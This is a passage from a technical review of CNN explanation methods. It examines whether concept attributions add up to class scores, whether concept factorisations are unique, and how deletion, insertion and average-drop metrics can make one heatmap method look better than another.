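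CE-FAM accepts any word, but it uses CLIP to determine what counts as an example of it. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that CLIP tends to be influenced by prominent features and has difficulty with finer ones. The translation network may also pick up information that is in the classifier's activations but doesn't affect its decision. The masking step partly guards against this, because masking channels that don't affect the decision should leave the class probability unchanged.

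### Do the amounts add up to the score?

All of these methods attach numbers to concepts, but the numbers measure different things:

| | What the number measures | Adds up to the class score? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM with filter names | Channel weight, without the activation | No |
| *Building Blocks* | Activation times gradient | Only approximately in most layers |
| TCAV | Share of photographs with a positive sensitivity | No |
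| CRP | Relevance that passes through a channel | Yes, by design |
| CRAFT | Share of the variation in the output | No |
| CE-FAM | Fall in class probability as channels are masked | No |
| ConEx | Relative fall in class probability without a region | No |

CRAFT's Sobol indices measure how much each concept makes the class score vary, but not whether it raises or lowers the score. Suppose one concept adds 6 to a score and another subtracts 2, with no interaction between them. The variation each causes is proportional to the square of its effect, so the indices are 36/40 and 4/40, or 0.9 and 0.1. A reader could easily mistake the second concept for weak support, although it counted against the class. This does little harm when ranking concepts, and Fel and colleagues showed that removing concepts in Sobol order lowers the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order.

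ConEx's weights can add up to far more than 1. If a network needs both the beak and the wings to recognise a bird, blanking out either might reduce the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Each then gets a weight of 0.89, for a total of 1.78. CE-FAM has the further problem that two words may depend on the same channels, so both get credit for the same fall in probability.

CRP's contributions add up to the total relevance, but as with XGrad-CAM, that doesn't make them correct. A rule that passed all of a unit's relevance to its first input would also preserve the total.

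If a network ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, as is common, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders could split a class score exactly into a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. The score in such a network is $w \cdot a$ plus a constant, where $a$ is the vector of pooled activations and $w$ is the vector of weights for the class. Writing $a$ as a sum of concepts plus an error term would show the sign and size of each concept's contribution, and how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained.

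### Would the same concepts appear again?

Even an exact sum depends on the choice of concepts, which the activations may not determine. For example, three crops might have activations of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) in two channels. If a factorisation uses (2, 1) and (1, 2) as its concepts, the first crop contains one unit of the first concept and none of the second. If it uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the same crop contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. Both factorisations reproduce all the activations exactly without negative numbers.

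If the class score is the first activation minus the second, the first crop scores 1. A single concept contributes all of that score under the first factorisation, while under the second, one concept contributes 2 and the other −1. Someone reading the two explanations would conclude that the network had decided in different ways, although the network had not changed.

Fel and colleagues state that the factorisation is generally not unique, and their solver is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum. Real activations allow fewer factorisations than three crops do, but the number of concepts and the choice of crops and layer still affect the result. Repeating the procedure with different crops and starting values would show which concepts recur. Without this check, a reader can't tell whether "ski pants" is a stable part of how the network recognises shovels or one of several ways to divide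 the same activations.

TCAV includes a check of this kind because any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors for a concept, each against a different batch of random photographs, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against results that depend on which random photographs were drawn, but it doesn't vary the concept's own examples. If all the striped examples happen to be animals, all 500 vectors may partly represent "animal". The examples can also be deliberately manipulated, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* studies adversarial attacks on concept-based tools such as TCAV.

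## What does it show when a new method beats Grad-CAM or filter pictures?

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually show its output beside a Grad-CAM heatmap or an older filter picture, and many report that the new method scored better than this baseline. The comparison supports different conclusions depending on whether they use the baseline to make the new method's output look different, to check its results, or to compare scores.

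### Foil, check or competitor

Zhang and colleagues compare their method's output with Grad-CAM and a CNN visualisation in the opening figure of *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, which gives no scores. One example is enough to show that only their output includes names and amounts. But the figure gives no reason to believe the amounts, because made-up percentages for "head" and "feet" would look just as good.

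Chen and colleagues also cited Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence that their additive explainer was correct. Such a comparison can expose a gross error. If the explainer credits the tail and the heatmap is bright only on the head, at least one of them is probably wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the explainer is correct. The explainer gave one bird's torso a much larger share of the score than its head, but a heatmap that was bright over the whole bird would fit the reverse just as well. The two methods also share a source of error, because the prior loss pulls the explainer towards the proportions of Grad-CAM's channel weights.

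How strongly agreement with Grad-CAM supports an explanation depends on how often Grad-CAM also agrees with wrong explanations. Suppose that half of a method's explanations are correct, and that Grad-CAM agrees with 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, because nearly all the explanations, correct or wrong, point to the animal. Agreement then raises the chance that an explanation is correct from 50% to only 53%.

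When a new method beats Grad-CAM or filter pictures, the result shows that it scored better on a particular task, with the networks and images tested. The result may also show that the new method describes the network more accurately, but that depends on how the test works.

### How the tests score a heatmap

The deletion test removes a photograph's pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and records the class probability after each step. If the heatmap ranks the pixels the network used highest, the probability should fall quickly. For example, a network might give a probability of 0.9 for "hen" to a photograph divided into four patches. Heatmap A ranks the patches as head, body, grass and sky, and heatmap B reverses that order.

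| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The score is the area under the curve, with the share of the image removed running from 0 to 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.275 for heatmap A and 0.70 for heatmap B, so A does better. The score depends only on how a heatmap ranks the parts of the image, so values of 0.9 for the head and 0.1 for the body would score the same as 0.51 and 0.49, provided both heatmaps ranked the grass and sky lower. A good deletion score is therefore not evidence that a heatmap's values are right.

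Insertion instead starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Average drop does use the heatmap's values. The program multiplies the photograph by the heatmap, which darkens the regions with low values, and classifies the result. If $y_i$ is the class probability for photograph $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability after masking, then over $N$ photographs

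$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_i \frac{\max(0,\, y_i - o_i)}{y_i} .$$

If one photograph's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the drops are 25% and 0%, and the average drop is 12.5%. A companion measure, average increase, is the share of photographs whose probability rises, which is 50% in this example.

A heatmap that contains no information can get a perfect average drop score. If its value is 1 everywhere, it leaves the photograph unchanged and scores 0%. Average increase gives that heatmap the worst possible score, but a heatmap that dims only a little background could do well on both measures. One remedy in the review by Eshghi and colleagues is ADCC, a composite score that balances average drop against the heatmap's coherence and complexity.

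### Masked images that the network never saw

The deletion, insertion and average drop metrics all test the network on images unlike its training photographs. Suppose a black patch over a hen's head lowers the predicted probability of "hen" from 0.9 to 0.4, and the same patch over empty sky lowers it to 0.5. Most of the fall then comes from the patch itself, not from hiding the head.

Remove-and-retrain avoids this problem. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then train a new network on the masked images so that it is familiar with the masks before testing. If this network does much worse than one trained after random removal, the heatmaps had highlighted useful information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in the benchmark's original study.

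However, retraining means testing a different network, which may learn to recognise hens by their wings even if the original relied entirely on the head. The outline of the removed area may also give away the class, for example if it is shaped like a hen. A later method, ROAD, keeps the original network and is meant to remove pixels in a way that leaves the image closer to the images it was trained on.

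*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. The study tested heatmaps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It repeated the same deletion test on 116 scans with different ways of removing a patch. "Black" and "white" were fixed values well outside the range of the scans, while "minimum" was the lowest value in each scan. Attention masking prevents the transformer from using a patch at all, so it needs no replacement value. Lower scores are better:

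| | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008 with black patches but by 0.176 with attention masking, although the network and the heatmaps were the same. HiResCAM did worse than the random order with black patches. The first few black patches probably ruin the prediction wherever they are, so a good ranking can add little.

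The top-ranked method also switched between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention from all the layers with class gradients. This switch may be due to chance, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column, although the study emphasises such changes. The stronger finding is that a poor replacement value can make a useful heatmap look worthless.

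The results come from one transformer, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Attention masking also has no direct equivalent in a CNN. A convolution needs a value at every pixel, so anyone who runs a deletion test on a CNN has to choose a replacement value for the deleted pixels.

### New heatmap methods in 2026

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) combined the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM in *Fusion-CAM*. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Fusion-CAM had an average drop of 13.25%, compared with 20.13% for Score-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. It also did better than both on insertion. On deletion, though, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 18.23% against 19.26% for Fusion-CAM.

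Fusion-CAM's design helps explain its success on average drop. It removes the weakest 10% of the Grad-CAM map, then masks the photograph with each map it will combine and records the class score. It subtracts the score for a black image and uses the result as the map's weight. When it combines the maps, it favours the larger of two values where they agree and moves towards their average where they don't. The weights are very close to what average drop measures, so the method partly selects for the metric later used to evaluate it.

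Simply adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps reduced the average drop to 17.96%, a better score than either map got alone. The sum probably leaves more of the photograph visible, which would improve this score without revealing anything new about the network. Fusion-CAM took about 4.2 seconds per image, roughly 150 times as long as Grad-CAM.

ADAPT-CAM's results also differ by measure. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, designed it to give less weight to channels whose gradients change quickly and to fade out those that contribute least. It computes its main settings separately for each image. On 500 ImageNet photographs with a DenseNet-121, its average drop was 16.8%, against 38.9% for Grad-CAM++ and 52.8% for Grad-CAM. But its insertion score was 0.582, against 0.578 for Grad-CAM++, a lead of about a third of the standard error.

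Insertion and deletion scores depend on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, while average drop also depends on how dark the rest of the image becomes. The CNN results therefore suggest that ADAPT-CAM mainly changed how much of the photograph remains visible. It had a clearer advantage on DINOv2, a transformer, where its deletion score was 0.104 and the best competitor's was 0.315.

Grad-CAM's own score varies widely between papers. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its average drop was 54.1% in the tests by Sahar and colleagues and 26.3% in those by Dekdegue and colleagues. The two groups used different samples of photographs, and the first measured the probability of the predicted class, while the second used the correct class. A new method with an average drop of 30% would beat Grad-CAM's score from the first paper but not the one from the second.

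Adjoint inversion, the method Shu used to trace each channel back to the pixels, has the largest deletion gap. Its heatmap is the strength of the combined class image at each pixel. For a ConvNeXt-Base on the CUB bird photographs, its deletion score was 0.164, compared with 0.409 for the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. On photographs of pets, the scores were 0.384 and 0.571.

The result was almost the reverse when measured by overlap with the outline of the bird. Score-CAM had the highest overlap, 0.576, and adjoint inversion had the lowest of the four methods, 0.319. Shu explains that adjoint inversion marks small distinguishing parts rather than the whole bird. This is plausible because a network may need only a few parts, and because the method's brightest point fell on the bird 88.8% of the time, more often than any other method's.

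Resolution is another possible explanation for the deletion gap. The last feature maps of this ConvNeXt have only 7 by 7 cells for a standard photograph, while adjoint inversion gives a value for every pixel. Removing thin lines of pixels along edges could disrupt the network in a way that removing a smooth block does not. Insertion also improved by about 13 percentage points on CUB, so strange images are less likely to account for the whole difference. But Shu reports neither the replacement value nor a random control. Averaging the new heatmaps down to 7 by 7 cells and repeating the test would show how much of the lead comes from resolution.

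### When Grad-CAM beats its successor

Newer methods don't always beat Grad-CAM. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on a small CNN that recognises 38 hand signs. Over 200 test images, the average drop in the network's confidence after masking with the heatmaps was 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for Grad-CAM++, and a smaller drop is better.

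Ahmed and Syfullah point to the size of the bright areas. Grad-CAM++ marked mainly the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. They conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand. Average drop alone can't establish this, because it favours larger areas. But deletion and insertion compare equal numbers of pixels, and they also favoured Grad-CAM. On deletion, Grad-CAM scored 0.081, Grad-CAM++ 0.110 and a random order 0.211. On insertion, Grad-CAM scored 0.888, Grad-CAM++ 0.774 and a random order 0.605.

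In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) repeated the comparison on a network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. The two papers share two authors and use networks with similar building blocks, so their results are not fully independent. The ranking reversed with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM++ had the lower average drop in both the Fusion-CAM and ADAPT-CAM papers.

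On deletion, where lower scores are better, both methods did worse than a random order in the plant study, scoring 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and carries evidence all over, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue, while random removal damages all of it. They therefore consider insertion and average drop more informative for these images. On insertion, the heatmaps beat the random order only slightly, scoring 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

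The random order may also have won partly because removed pixels took their values from a blurred copy of the image. Replacing one connected region this way looks like blur, while replacing scattered pixels looks more like noise, which this network handles badly. In a separate test, its accuracy stayed above 90% at all but the most extreme blur setting, but fell to 20.2% at worst with random noise. Without the random order in the comparison, the average drop would have looked like a clear success for Grad-CAM.

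### Scoring a heatmap against a list of concepts

Comparisons are even harder when the new method produces a different kind of explanation. Göller and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and CRAFT, which finds combinations of channels that act as concepts, on 90 network snapshots. The snapshots covered VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny at ten stages of training on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They were studying how a network's design and accuracy affect its explanations, but their results also show why the two methods can't simply be ranked against each other.

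Göller and colleagues scored the faithfulness of both Grad-CAM and CRAFT by how well importance matched the change in the prediction after removal. They also scored CRAFT, but not Grad-CAM, on removing the most important concepts first and on retraining without them. Those two scores rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for VGG-16, while the shared score showed no consistent trend. They conclude that explanations were generally more faithful for the more complex networks. Their evidence comes from CRAFT, so the conclusion may not apply to Grad-CAM.

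Even a measure with the same name can count different things. "Complexity" depends on the features in a Grad-CAM heatmap but on the number of concepts in a CRAFT explanation, so the two scores cannot be compared directly. The researchers used a standard software package for Grad-CAM and wrote their own adaptations of the measures for CRAFT.

CRAFT's combined heatmaps were much less sensitive than Grad-CAM's, meaning they changed much less when the image changed slightly. The researchers attribute this to heavy smoothing, because CRAFT averages over space and merges several concept maps. Low sensitivity can therefore result from blurring. The two methods also ranked the networks in opposite orders, with VGG-16 the most sensitive under Grad-CAM and the least sensitive under CRAFT.

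In the tests that randomise a network's weights, Grad-CAM's scores were zero or very small, nominally a near-perfect result. Göller and colleagues conclude instead that these versions of the test are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

A fairer comparison would use a task that either method could fail, such as helping people predict the network's answers. When Fel and colleagues ran such a test, CRAFT clearly beat Grad-CAM on images of huskies and wolves but not on images of foxes.

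### New filter pictures against old ones

People found the filter pictures made by VITAL and EnergyDPS clearer than those made by older methods such as MACO. This is good evidence that the pictures have improved, but people who want to understand a filter can also look at the photographs that activate it most strongly.

Neither the VITAL study nor the EnergyDPS study tested whether the new pictures help people predict a filter's response better than real photographs do. The comparison with photographs mattered most on this task, because photographs had beaten synthetic pictures in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. We can't tell from higher clarity ratings whether the new pictures would match photographs.

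Shu compared adjoint inversion with older ways of turning activations back into images, scoring each result by its structural similarity to the original photograph. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adjoint inversion scored 0.417, compared with 0.075 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method and 0.159 for a trained inverter of the kind described in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*.

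The new method had two advantages in this comparison. Its few parameters were trained to reduce the difference from the original photograph, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's method tries to match activations. It also uses gradients from every layer, computed for that photograph, while the older methods work from the deepest activations alone. Deconvolution gets similar information from its switches. Much of the detail in a sharper picture may therefore come from information that the deepest layer no longer holds.

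The size at which the pictures are scored can also reverse the result. Shu tested a ResNet-18 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224. At the larger size, the trained inverter beat adjoint inversion by 0.603 to 0.329. When Shu shrank the same outputs to 32 by 32 pixels and scored them again, adjoint inversion won by 0.444 to 0.275.

### What a fair comparison needs

All the methods should use the same layer and take the feature maps from exactly the same point in it. This is easy to check with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Both end in global average pooling, so XGrad-CAM should produce the same heatmap as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, as HiResCAM does. Yet Sahar and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.097 for Grad-CAM and 0.184 for XGrad-CAM on DenseNet-121, and Dekdegue and colleagues report average drops of 26.3% and 22.5% on ResNet-50.

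The most likely cause is that the programs took the maps from a slightly earlier point or from different points. On DenseNet-121, the unexplained difference is 0.087, about ten times ADAPT-CAM's lead of 0.008 over Grad-CAM on the same measure. Researchers who include both older methods in a paper can use them to test their own software before drawing conclusions about a new method.

The methods should also explain the same target. ADAPT-CAM takes its gradients from the softmax probability, which its tests also measure, while Grad-CAM normally uses the score before softmax. The mismatch is larger when one heatmap is specific to a class and the other isn't. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking was 0.336, better than the 0.407 for the transformer's last-layer attention, which is the same for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over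 the three classes, using absolute gradients, its score worsened to 0.475, worse than attention's. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore have come from its maps being class-specific.

Every method needs to be tested with the same replacement value, but a single value may hide a real difference or create a false one. A ranking that holds with a blurred copy, an average colour and a fixed value is more convincing than a larger lead with only one of them. The methods also need to be compared on the same images. Sahar and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.582 for ADAPT-CAM in their main test on DenseNet-121, but 0.674 in a second experiment on 250 images, a difference far larger than its lead over Grad-CAM++.

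The comparison should use a task that both methods are meant to perform. If the new method names features and measures how much each contributed, a heatmap alone is too weak a baseline. A list of named filters, with each filter's weight multiplied by its activation, is a better baseline, and Grad-CAM's calculations almost provide it. A new kind of filter picture should be compared with a set of real photographs, by testing how well people can use each to predict the filter's responses to images they haven't seen.

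Finally, every comparison needs a random control that resembles the heatmaps being tested. The plant study suggests that scattered random pixels are a poor match for Grad-CAM's smooth regions. A better control would be the heatmap from another photograph of the same class, which would keep the typical size, smoothness and position of the bright area. If a method's heatmaps do no better than this control, they show only where such objects usually appear.
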